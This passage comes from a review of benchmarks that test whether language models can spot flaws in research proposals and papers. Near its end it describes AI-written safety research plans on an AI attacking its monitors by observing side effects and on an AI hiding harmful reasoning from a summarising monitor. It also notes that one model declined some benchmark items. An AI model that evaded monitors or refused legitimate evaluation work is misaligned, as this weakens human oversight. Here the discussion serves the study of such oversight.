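The designs come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or other special attention between 2024 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the experiments, planned a flaw for each and edited the text to introduce it. Ebadian and colleagues kept the planning separate from the editing so that the original and flawed versions would differ in method and not in style. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2 per cent of them, or roughly 20 words.

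An edit of that size could ruin the fine-tuning proposal by changing the comparison group from "models trained on an equal number of honest product descriptions" to "the same models before any fine-tuning". The rest of the plan would stay the same, but the experiment could no longer separate the effect of sales scripts from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

Each pair then had to pass a series of automatic checks, with one chance of repair:

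- The edited detail must depart from the published paper. Otherwise the supposed flaw might be a variant that the paper's researchers also ran.
- The edit must change the experiment. If one faithful implementation could satisfy both versions, they differ only in wording.
- A reader must be able to find the flaw from the proposal and a short statement of the research question, without the paper.
- Neither version may contain unnatural prose or any other clue to which one is the copy.

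Finally, Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a subset of models had solved in both presentation orders. The remaining pairs are harder than those the process typically produces, so every score is lower than it would be on the full set.

### Choosing between two designs and judging one

Each model evaluates each pair twice, with the original first and then with the copy first, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would earn credit 25 per cent of the time. A model that always chose the first design would score zero, even though half of its individual answers would be right.

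Two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, scored 77.9 per cent and about 79 per cent. But Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8 per cent of the items, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those. If each order is counted separately, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the two models scored 86 to 88 per cent.

A critic in a critique loop rarely has an undamaged version of the plan to compare with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore took 1,000 of the pairs and had the models score each design alone, from 0 to 100, three times. A pair counted as correct if the original's average score was higher than the damaged copy's, and ties counted as half. Guessing would again give 50 per cent. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had been with the designs side by side. Opus 5 was still the best at 68.8 per cent, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6. None of the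 other prompts the researchers tried, including a scoring guide written for each pair, closed the gap.

By a rough calculation, a critic that scores the sound design above the flawed one 68.8 per cent of the time would wrongly approve 36 per cent of flawed designs and wrongly reject 36 per cent of sound ones if it had to approve or reject each design. This assumes that the scores of sound and flawed designs vary independently and follow normal curves of equal width, whose centres must then lie about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and that the critic approves every design above the midpoint. Unrelated proposals also differ in topic and general quality, which would make sound and flawed designs even harder to separate by score.

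The accuracy figure depends only on the scores, though. A critic might give a design 75 out of 100 and still name the planted flaw in its comments, where a proposer could act on it. The figure therefore measures only how well the critic judges designs, which Saunders and colleagues had distinguished from how well it writes useful criticism.

### Which of the three faults the benchmark covers

Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight categories. The largest, at 20.5 per cent, is the confounded comparison. In this flaw, something else changes along with the factor under study, as in the edited fine-tuning proposal. Other categories cover unfair comparisons, measures that don't match the claim, and theorems whose conditions the experiment no longer meets.

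Circular designs fall mainly under "circular evaluation". The categories seem to be listed in descending order of frequency, with circular evaluation between one at 7.8 per cent and one at 2.8 per cent. If so, it contains perhaps 50 to 145 items. The 2.8 per cent category is data leakage, in which a method uses information it should not have, such as test examples or statistics computed from them. Some leakage is also circular, because the same information helps to build the method and to check it. The brain-scan analysis of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, in which the test half of the data had influenced the selection, would be an example.

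"Blocked mechanism" is the category closest to an untestable null. The edit removes the situation in which the mechanism would be useful, so the experiment cannot show whether it works. In the reminder study, an equivalent edit would limit recruitment to patients who already take nearly every dose. A text message could hardly help them, and a null result would not show whether reminders help patients who forget. "Degenerate comparison" may overlap with this category. In ordinary statistical usage, a comparison is degenerate if it becomes trivial, for example because the two conditions turn out to be the same.

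The benchmark has no category for redundancy. The models judge one experiment at a time, while redundancy depends on the other experiments in the plan or on published work. Low statistical power has no category of its own either, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a critic would object to a sample of twenty models per group.

The headline scores also average over all eight categories, and most of the items have little to do with redundancy, circularity or untestable nulls. The 77.9 per cent therefore does not estimate how often Opus 5 would recognise a circular design. Stronger models beat weaker ones in every category, but Ebadian and colleagues found a less consistent pattern among the best models.

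### Why models prefer the flawed design

Many of the errors depend on the order of the two designs. Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 66 per cent of the time, but was right in both orders on only 43 per cent of the items. On 871 items, nearly half the benchmark, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Models usually did better when the original came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how a model judges the original.

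Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers checked the models' reasoning. For each item that a model got right in exactly one order, another model compared the reasoning behind the correct answer with a description of the planted flaw. To count as an exact match, the reasoning had to identify the altered detail, how it had changed and why the change did harm. Opus 4.6 met this standard on 801 of its 871 items, which means it explained the flaw correctly in one order and chose the flawed design in the other. Across 19 models the share of exact matches was 85.5 per cent, and only 8 of 8,781 explanations missed the altered part of the design altogether.

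Order can affect even a model that answers correctly both times. Several models reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when the original came second. Order effects are a concern for systems that rank proposals by comparing pairs, as Co-Scientist does in its simulated debates. These systems can run every comparison in both orders and treat a pair as unresolved if the results differ, though this doubles the computation.

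Ebadian and colleagues also read the reasoning models gave when they chose the flawed design. Some models mistook specificity for rigour. An edit that adds an exact procedure can make a plan look more careful even if that procedure is the flaw. Others accepted a flawed step because it is common in the field, or repeated the flawed proposal's own justification. Occasionally a model relied on its memory of the published paper instead of the text it was given.

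These habits cause problems in a critique loop because the proposer produces the same features that mislead the critic. Language models write detailed plans with a reason for every choice, and they tend to follow common practice. The circular brain-imaging analyses were common practice in 2008, so a critic that treated convention as a sign of validity would have approved them.

In other cases the model identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. It listed weaknesses in both designs, including the one that invalidated the experiment, and then based its decision on other factors. MECA's separate ratings are meant to prevent this, but they only help if the critic identifies the flaw as blocking.

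Longer reasoning improved every model whose reasoning length the researchers could vary, with diminishing returns. It usually didn't make up for using a weaker model, as Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

### Naming the kind of flaw

A more pointed question might help a critic that often detects a flaw but underrates it. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 items that at least one of three strong models (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) had got wrong. Opus 4.7 and Gemini both improved when the prompt disclosed that one design contained a planted flaw and asked which one. They improved again when the prompt also named the flaw's category, such as data leakage. This gave both models their largest additional gain.

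Part of the improvement over the original prompt may come from the researchers choosing items the model had already failed. A model that failed an item partly by bad luck will sometimes pass it on a second attempt, whatever the prompt. Grouping neurons by their activity before a treatment causes the same problem, regression to the mean. The choice of items doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of hint, so the evidence that naming the category helps is stronger.

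A checklist gives a critic less help than the hint, which reveals that a flaw exists and which of eight questions will expose it. With a checklist, the critic must answer all eight questions about every proposal, and for a sound one the right answer is "no" each time. A model that has to look for leakage may report some where there is none. The experiment could not measure such false alarms because every pair in the benchmark contains a flawed design. The gain from naming the category is probably an upper limit on what a checklist would achieve.

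Another prompt, closer to what a real loop could do, supplied separate critiques of each design, sorted by severity, without revealing that either had been tampered with. This also raised accuracy, more for Opus 4.7 than for Gemini. Opus 4.7 was most accurate with the critiques and both hints together, while Gemini gained nothing further once the prompt gave the category.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in finished astrophysics papers and compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The longer prompt raised detection from 37 to 53 per cent for Opus 4.7 and from 12 to 37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, which found about 60 per cent either way. On clean copies of the papers, false-positive rates were below 10 per cent for most systems, though they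 varied with the prompt. These results are encouraging for checklists, but the planted errors were mostly wrong numbers, faulty equations and misquoted sources. Deciding whether an experiment is redundant or circular takes more judgement, and a critic that has to check for these flaws every time may well raise more false alarms.

### How far to trust the labels

A model that chooses the "flawed" design has made no mistake if the planted change does no harm. To find out how often planted changes are harmless, Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 items. Each reviewer first compared the two designs without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential.

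Reviewers accepted 166 of the 210 items. The sample deliberately contained many items that the best models had failed, so the researchers reweighted the results to match the whole benchmark and estimated that 86 per cent of its items are valid (95 per cent confidence interval 81 to 91). Reviewers accepted about 93 per cent of the items on which at least two of the three reference models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had succeeded in both orders, and 66 per cent of those on which all three had failed.

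So about a third of the hardest items may be errors in the benchmark. In most of the rejected cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but considered the result a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. One wrote that both choices were valid and that researchers should probably report both. All three models failed on 290 items, so the other 66 per cent still amounts to about 190 valid flaws, or one in ten across the benchmark.

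The audit is limited because only one person reviewed each item, and because people may accept a flaw more easily once someone has explained it. In a blind comparison before the explanation, reviewers preferred the flawed design in 73 of the 210 cases, and they later accepted the flaw as real in 46 of these. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the blind choices as a measure of human skill, because the sample was unusually hard and the comparison served mainly to make reviewers engage with both designs.

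They call their accuracy figures optimistic for other reasons. Each item has a single flaw in a fixed context, and the matching sound design draws attention to the altered detail. A real proposal may have several weaknesses that interact, and some choices can only be settled by running both versions and comparing them. The original papers were also among the best at their conferences and probably clearer than most, which may make a planted flaw stand out.

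Removing easy items has the opposite effect. A critic that fails on 22 per cent of a filtered benchmark might miss a far smaller share of flaws in ordinary proposals, if most of those flaws are obvious. Nobody knows how common each kind of flaw is in practice, so the scores are better for comparing models and prompts than for predicting how many bad experiments a critic would let through.

### Errors planted in finished papers

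A finished paper gives a critic more to work with than a proposal does, because its results may contradict its text. In 2025, automatic reviewers made poor use of this. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing so that the evidence no longer supported the claims. In one paper, they changed the claim that a model outperformed text-only baselines and earlier speech methods to say that it outperformed "all existing models". In another, which reported a 5 per cent gain in accuracy, they inserted a second gain of 7 per cent that no experiment had measured.

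Dycke and Gurevych made 391 copies with broken logic and, for comparison, 540 copies with harmless changes such as British spelling. If an automatic reviewer noticed the broken logic, its reviews of those copies should contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores. They found no significant difference on any of these measures for any automatic reviewer they tested.

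This is a null result, so it matters whether the test could have detected an effect. Dycke and Gurevych included a positive control, an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted error and lowered its score. It differed clearly on all three measures, with an average effect of 1.70 standard deviations, against 0.13 for the most responsive real reviewer. But a reviewer that reports every error is easy to detect. The control also paraphrased the same review for each copy of a paper, while the real reviewers often changed their opinions when only the spelling or layout changed. Between 27 and 57 per cent of their assertions overlapped from one version to the next. With that much variation, the test might not have distinguished a reviewer that caught one error in twenty from one that caught none. The experiment does rule out that the real reviewers reliably noticed such errors and changed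 their reviews accordingly.

That study used models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now old, so its result describes the automatic reviewers of that time. Dycke and Gurevych planted overstated or contradicted claims but did not change the experimental designs, so their study does not directly test whether reviewers can detect redundancy, circularity or untestable nulls.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested more directly whether models could locate an error. They used language models to insert errors that invalidate a key claim, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Each model under test returned a ranked list of suspect passages. GPT-5 performed best, placing the right passage in its top ten for 39.1 per cent of the errors. Even a successful list contained up to nine other passages, so a proposer who received it would have to work out which complaint mattered.

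Results from 2026 are better, though the errors differ too much for a direct comparison. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included the correct versions. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, the detection rates of the best and worst of three leading models differed by almost 50 percentage points.

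Special training in reviewing did not make up for using a weaker model. PaperAudit-Bench (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a set of machine-learning papers with synthetic errors, and it comes with a detector built on a small open model, Qwen3-14B. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran this detector on their own planted errors, it found less than 3 per cent of them, even in machine learning.

Tools helped where a model could not settle the matter by reading. With the same long instructions, Opus 4.7 found 79 per cent of the numerical errors in astrophysics when it could only read, and 91 per cent when it could also write and run code. There were only about 45 such errors, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A power calculation is the same kind of numerical check, so a critic with a code tool could calculate which effects a sample of twenty can detect instead of guessing.

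In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 error types that includes problems with statistics, measurement and causal inference. Current models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30.

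Different systems missed different errors. Together they caught 93, while running the same model three times caught no additional errors. This supports the worry that a critic built on the proposer's model will miss the same errors as the proposer, and it suggests that adding a different model to the loop helps more than running the same one again.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the study plan, made beforehand) and the statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether they tried many analyses and kept the best. Untestable nulls in proposals often result from omissions too, when the text contains no false statement but lacks a power calculation, a positive control or a smallest effect of interest. A critic that looks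 only for mistakes in what is written will miss these gaps. One that works from a list of what a plan should contain, as the critical reviewer does in the physics system of Moreno and colleagues, has a better chance of catching them.

GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Some probably were, since the original papers had faults of their own. Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors with 227 comments, so it could be the more useful critic for a proposer who must answer every objection.

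SPOT, which Son, Hong and colleagues published in 2025, uses real errors instead of planted ones. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), it consists of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors later acknowledged and that can be detected from the paper alone. Dycke and Gurevych cite it among the studies in which automatic reviewers missed obvious errors, but the models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

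SPOT counts any complaint that doesn't match an acknowledged error as a false positive, although the authors may have acknowledged only some of their mistakes. In one documented case mentioned in the survey, a model found a true error outside the reference list. A low precision score on SPOT is therefore weak evidence that a critic raises many false alarms. The acknowledged errors are also a selective sample, because researchers correct or retract a paper when something in it is wrong, but seldom because an experiment was redundant or a null result uninformative.

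## Tests on real proposals judged by experts

Planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes researchers make. Tests on real proposals avoid this problem, but their reference labels depend on expert judgement. Two benchmarks from 2026 use real proposals. SoundnessBench tests whether models can tell sound research designs from flawed ones, and TASTE tests whether they can predict which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. Neither records the type of flaw, so neither gives separate detection rates for redundancy, circularity or untestable nulls.

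### Turning papers back into proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness out of 4, separately from its overall merit. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and close to agreement. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and flawed if it was at most 2, and dropped the rest. This left 641 sound and 458 flawed papers, about 3 per cent of the submissions. Many ordinary proposals would score between 2 and 3, so the test is easier than real screening.

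Gemini 2.5 Pro then reduced each paper to a proposal with a hypothesis and a set of planned experiments, keeping the paper's wording where it could and leaving out the results. An automatic check split each proposal into individual claims and searched the paper for support for each one. Proposals stayed in the benchmark if the paper supported at least 70 per cent of their claims.

The reviewers who supplied SoundnessBench's labels had read the full papers, so they may have marked some down for disappointing results that no reader of the plan could have foreseen. The extraction instructions also told Gemini to omit numerical values, to keep results out of the plans. Some sample sizes remained, but a critic will often lack the figures for a power calculation. SoundnessBench is therefore a poor test of whether critics notice that a study is too small for its null result to be informative.

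### One prompt approves too much, the other too little

Each of 12 models read the hypothesis and experiments, wrote a justification, and rated the proposal as high or low in rigour. The ordinary prompt defined low-rigour proposals as having a vague or trivial hypothesis, missing controls, weak measures or fundamental flaws. Under the strict prompt, models were to default to "low", choose "high" only if the evidence of rigour was clear, and prefer "low" if information was incomplete.

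With the ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0 per cent of the flawed proposals and 91.8 per cent of the sound ones. With the strict prompt, these averages fell to 19.9 and 36.2 per cent. The project page of Ho and colleagues lists each model's errors, and a selection follows.

| Model | False approvals, ordinary prompt | False rejections, ordinary prompt | False approvals, strict prompt | False rejections, strict prompt |
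|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 0.6% | 60.7% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 8.2% | 19.9% | 63.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 made by far the fewest false approvals, but with the strict prompt it rejected every proposal in the benchmark. A critique loop that runs until such a critic approves would never end. Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt made about as many false approvals and false rejections as GPT-5.4 with the ordinary one. Much of the apparent difference between the two models is therefore in how readily they approve proposals.

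### What happens to 100 proposals

Suppose a proposer writes 100 proposals, 40 of them flawed, and the critic performs like the average model in the benchmark. With the ordinary prompt, the critic passes 74.0 per cent of the flawed proposals and 91.8 per cent of the 60 sound ones.

| | No critic | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals passed | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Sound proposals passed | 60 | 55 | 22 |
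| Total passed | 100 | 85 | 30 |
| Flawed share of those passed | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Sound proposals lost | 0 | 5 | 38 |

The ordinary prompt barely improves on having no critic. The strict prompt prevents 22 more flawed experiments, but it also stops 33 more sound ones. Picking 30 proposals at random would give about 12 flawed and 18 sound, so the strict critic's selection is only four proposals better than chance.

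The strict critic's rejections are even less informative. It rejects 70 proposals, of which 32 (46 per cent) are flawed, compared with 40 per cent of all the proposals. A proposer therefore learns almost nothing from a rejection about whether the plan needs fixing. The ordinary critic rejects only 15 proposals, but about 68 per cent of those are flawed.

If a model gives each proposal an internal quality score, a stricter prompt raises the score needed to pass. This reduces false approvals even if the scores are inaccurate, and a critic that rejects everything makes no false approvals. A more discerning critic's scores for sound and flawed proposals would overlap less, so it could reject more flawed proposals without rejecting more sound ones.

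The results show no such improvement. The difference between the approval rates for sound and flawed proposals was 18 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one. If scores for sound and flawed proposals follow normal curves of equal width, as assumed in the rough calculation for Tampered ML, the centres of the two curves would be about 0.75 standard deviations apart with the ordinary prompt and 0.49 with the strict one. Averaging over models with different pass marks distorts these figures somewhat, but the distance also fell for Opus 4.6 alone, from 1.3 to 1.0.

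The strict prompt can still be the right choice if experiments are expensive and proposals are easy to write. With the strict prompt, the proposer in the example runs 1.4 experiments for each sound one, compared with 1.5 under the ordinary prompt. However, it must write 4.6 proposals for each sound experiment instead of 1.8.

### Experts who saw only the plan

To find out whether the reviewers' knowledge of the results had distorted the labels, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experiments alone, without seeing the original labels. Each proposal had one judge. Against these new labels, the models' false-approval rate with the ordinary prompt was still 64.8 per cent, and they approved about 91 per cent of the sound proposals. With the strict prompt, the false-approval rate fell to 15 per cent, but the models approved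 only about a third of the sound proposals.

The published percentages imply that the experts' labels match those based on ICLR scores for 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80 per cent. The experts called 241 proposals unsound, while 208 were unsound by their ICLR scores. In 50 of the 67 disagreements, the expert rejected a plan that ICLR's reviewers had considered sound. Perhaps those papers had convincing results or details that the extract left out.

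These counts also allow a comparison that Ho and colleagues don't make. If the ICLR scores are the reference, the experts approved 8 per cent of the flawed proposals and rejected 42 per cent of the sound ones, so their approval rates for the two groups differed by 50 percentage points. On the same proposals and reference, the best model by this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with the ordinary prompt, had a difference of 38 points. The experts separated the two groups better, but they rejected many plans that later became well-regarded papers. Ho and colleagues caution that the expert judgements do not show the best that humans can do.

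With the strict prompt, the models rejected 61 per cent of the sound papers that ICLR had also selected for a talk or other distinction, so generous labels do not fully explain the false rejections.

### Looking for other explanations

Many of the papers and reviews were public before the models' training ended. Having memorized the reviews should make flawed papers easier for a model to identify, so memorization is unlikely to explain the false approvals. The rate was 77 per cent on papers submitted for 2026, which models with earlier training cutoffs are less likely to have been trained on. Removing the names of methods changed the results by about one point.

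Ho and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made little difference to how leniently the open model Qwen3.5 judged proposals under the ordinary prompt. Versions with and without the tuning both approved about 81 per cent of flawed proposals and 93 per cent of sound ones. In the same family, a model with 35 billion parameters approved more flawed proposals than one with 2 billion (81 per cent against 69). It also approved more sound proposals, by a wider margin (93 per cent against 72), so it was more lenient but also somewhat better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

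Ho and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule that classified each proposal by length alone, with a cut-off midway between the average lengths of sound and flawed proposals. It approved 63 per cent of the sound proposals and 42 per cent of the flawed ones, a difference of 22 points, compared with 18 for the average model. The rule had some advantage because its cut-off was calculated using the labels. Still, a critic that separates sound from flawed proposals no better than length does is of little use. GPT-5.4 clearly beat the rule, with a difference of 39 points.

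Access to the literature didn't solve the problem either. The ScholarEval system extracts the methods from a proposal, searches for earlier work on each, scores each method's soundness from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. Ho and colleagues ran it on SoundnessBench and looked at 350 proposals for which it had found literature on every method. With a pass mark of 5 or 6 it approved all of them, and at 7 it rejected fewer than 3 per cent of the flawed ones. At 8 it approved 73 per cent of the sound proposals and 66 per cent of the flawed ones.

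Ho and colleagues consider this modestly better than either prompt on the same proposals, because the errors are more evenly balanced. But it is weak evidence of discernment, since the difference of 7 points has a standard error of about 5 and could easily be chance. It also makes sense that literature on each method gives little help. Every method in the fine-tuning proposal might have a good record, and the experiment could still be circular because the same classifier selects the scripts and scores the answers.

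### Flaws that models see and discount

GPT-5.4's verdicts do depend on the experimental plan. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, as if the reminder study measured tablet-taking by house prices. GPT-5.4's approvals fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. This is an easy positive control. The same model approved 35 per cent of the proposals with natural flaws, so its success with absurd mismatches doesn't show how it handles a subtle dependence between selection and testing. Ho and colleagues report the test only for GPT-5.4.

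One of their examples of a false approval comes close to a circular design. FreeLM is a small language model trained on ordinary text and on tasks rewritten as true-or-false judgements. Its developers planned to show that it handles standard language tasks without fine-tuning, and to compare it with larger models such as GPT-3. ICLR's reviewers objected that FreeLM's training had included examples from the test tasks or similar ones. If so, the claim that the model needs no fine-tuning for those tasks partly follows from its training.

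A careful reader could have found this in the plan. One experiment removes four datasets from FreeLM's training to test it on unfamiliar tasks, and two of those four are among the seven tasks in the main comparison. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved the proposal. Gemini praised its controls. Opus questioned the comparison with GPT-3, but only because the models differ so much in size. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the training format might give FreeLM an advantage and that the plan didn't explain how it would prevent contamination.

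Another proposal claimed that a speech system would be computationally efficient but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 called the omission important but still approved the plan. Opus suggested that the plan might cover the measurements implicitly. Ho and colleagues hypothesise from such cases that familiar datasets and a long list of experiments may outweigh a gap the model has already recognised. They chose the examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Ebadian and colleagues did see the same pattern in Tampered ML.

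This failure is less serious for a critique loop than it looks from the approval rate, because a proposer who reads GPT-5.4's comments still learns that the plan needs a measure of efficiency, even though the verdict is favourable. The comment is lost if the loop passes on only the verdict or stops as soon as the critic approves.

The newest models in SoundnessBench date from early 2026, so it does not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, which came out in June and July. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.6 on Tampered ML, so current critics may well do better than these averages. Claude Fable 5.1, which *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the most capable public model at its release, came out later and is in neither SoundnessBench nor TASTE.

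### Predicting what researchers prefer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, tested several of these newer models on a different task. They wanted to know whether models could help choose projects in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. In the main test, a model reads two short proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher scored higher.

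Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. It produced 80 drafts for each of 45 questions, and a series of automatic filters, with some human guidance, reduced these to three. The grading instructions included a test for redundancy, namely whether a sceptic could say what they would do differently because of the result. Researchers therefore saw only proposals that had passed an AI critic. The filters may have removed the flaws easiest for a model to detect, which would make the remaining choices harder for models.

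Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, because two people who have just talked tend to agree whether or not the discussion improved their judgement.

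The researchers also rated their confidence for each question. The table shows the percentage of preferences that members of the other pair agreed with. Guessing would give 50%.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose from 53 to 68 per cent only when the analysis also dropped preferences the researcher did not hold with strong confidence, which left 58 of 285 comparisons. Discussion may still have helped in those cases, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent agreement. But with so few comparisons, the gain from 59 to 68 per cent among confident researchers is only about one standard error.

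Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23 per cent, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In another 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. The rest involved confusing text, doubts about how well a proposal fitted its question, or other reasons. Discussion can correct a misreading or supply a missing reference, but it cannot easily settle how a future experiment will turn out or how much novelty matters. Reviewers of grant applications often disagree too.

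To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time. This estimate mostly combines scores from different people, because few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, they report 83 per cent agreement. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

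### How close the models came

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, at 60 per cent, followed by Kimi K3 at 59 and Grok 4.5 at 58. Opus 5 scored 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol 48. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60 per cent by luck, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence that it can predict expert preferences at all. Two other results count in its favour, though they come from the same small set of pairs. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent as the researchers let it reason for longer, and it scored 58 per cent when it rated proposals one at a time.

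The comparison with the human figure isn't entirely fair. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 apparently had no web search. Neither the researchers nor the model had much chance to check whether someone had already done the proposed work.

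The researchers and the models were both told to judge the quality of a proposal, not how well it answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42 per cent of the models' justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. A critic that sees the user's request could make the same error and approve a circular experiment because it is exactly what the user asked for.

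Baig and colleagues also prompted the five models separately to pick the more novel proposal in each pair. These picks correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but for most of the five models their correlation with the model's own overall preferences was close to zero. A separate question about overlap with earlier work could therefore give a critique loop information that an overall verdict leaves out. GPT-5.4's verdict on FreeLM similarly left out its own objections.

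### Redundancy and null results in TASTE

TASTE measures preference, and a researcher can prefer a flawed proposal on an important problem to a sound one on a trivial problem. The scoring guide encouraged this to some extent. Raters were asked to judge whether an idea was promising, since others would work out the details later, and not to mark it down for a poor choice of model or dataset. They might reasonably have treated a missing control as another such detail.

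Of these faults, the guide directly covers only overlap with prior work. Raters were to penalise a proposal if a well-known public paper had already done the work and the proposal added nothing new, but they could still reward a larger or more realistic version of an existing study. In one published discussion, two researchers disagreed about a simple test of whether attacks on a model leave detectable traces. One favoured it as a sensible foundation for later work, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They kept their different rankings. Labelling the proposal "redundant" would not have settled the matter, because they disagreed about how much a basic first test is worth.

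The paper and its appendices contain no rater comments about untestable designs, but two of the AI-written proposals show how the problem arises. One would test whether an AI system could attack its monitors more successfully if it could observe side effects such as delays. It compares attackers given only the monitoring rules, attackers also given records of earlier interactions, and attackers given the monitor's true settings. If the true settings help and the records do not, the useful information exists but the attackers failed to extract it. If neither helps, the proposed conclusion is that the side effects are irrelevant in that setting. But the attacking model might be too weak to use the information it is given, and the plan has no check for this.

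The other proposal comes from an earlier trial, in which Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. The proposed experiment would test whether an AI system can hide harmful reasoning from a second model that summarises its work for human overseers. The selectors ranked the proposal 37th of 74. The proposal includes the question of whether a failed attack would mean that the summaries are robust or that the researchers had chosen poor attacks, but two sentences later it describes failed attacks as useful evidence of robustness. A critic could have asked for a positive control, such as a deliberately weak summariser that at least some of the attacks should fool.

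## Tests of falsifiability and of overlap with earlier work

A null result is easier to interpret if the plan states in advance which result would refute its main hypothesis. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lit2Test, a benchmark built around this requirement.

Each of its 200 tasks gives a model four machine-learning papers on the same topic, with an unresolved disagreement that a small experiment could settle. In one task, a paper on answering questions about long documents says its retrieve-then-reason method reduces invented facts, while another says retrieving more text is enough. The model fills in six fields: the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest test that could decide it, the measure, the result that would support the hypothesis and the result that would refute it.

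Four models each wrote one proposal per task, giving six pairs per task and 1,200 in all. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the better proposal in each pair twice, once in each order, with the writers' identities hidden. It chose the same winner both times in 950 pairs. In the other 250, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie, and Wang and colleagues left these out of the ranking. Order mattered most in close contests, affecting 72 of the 200 pairs between the two best models but only 16 of the 200 between the best and the worst.

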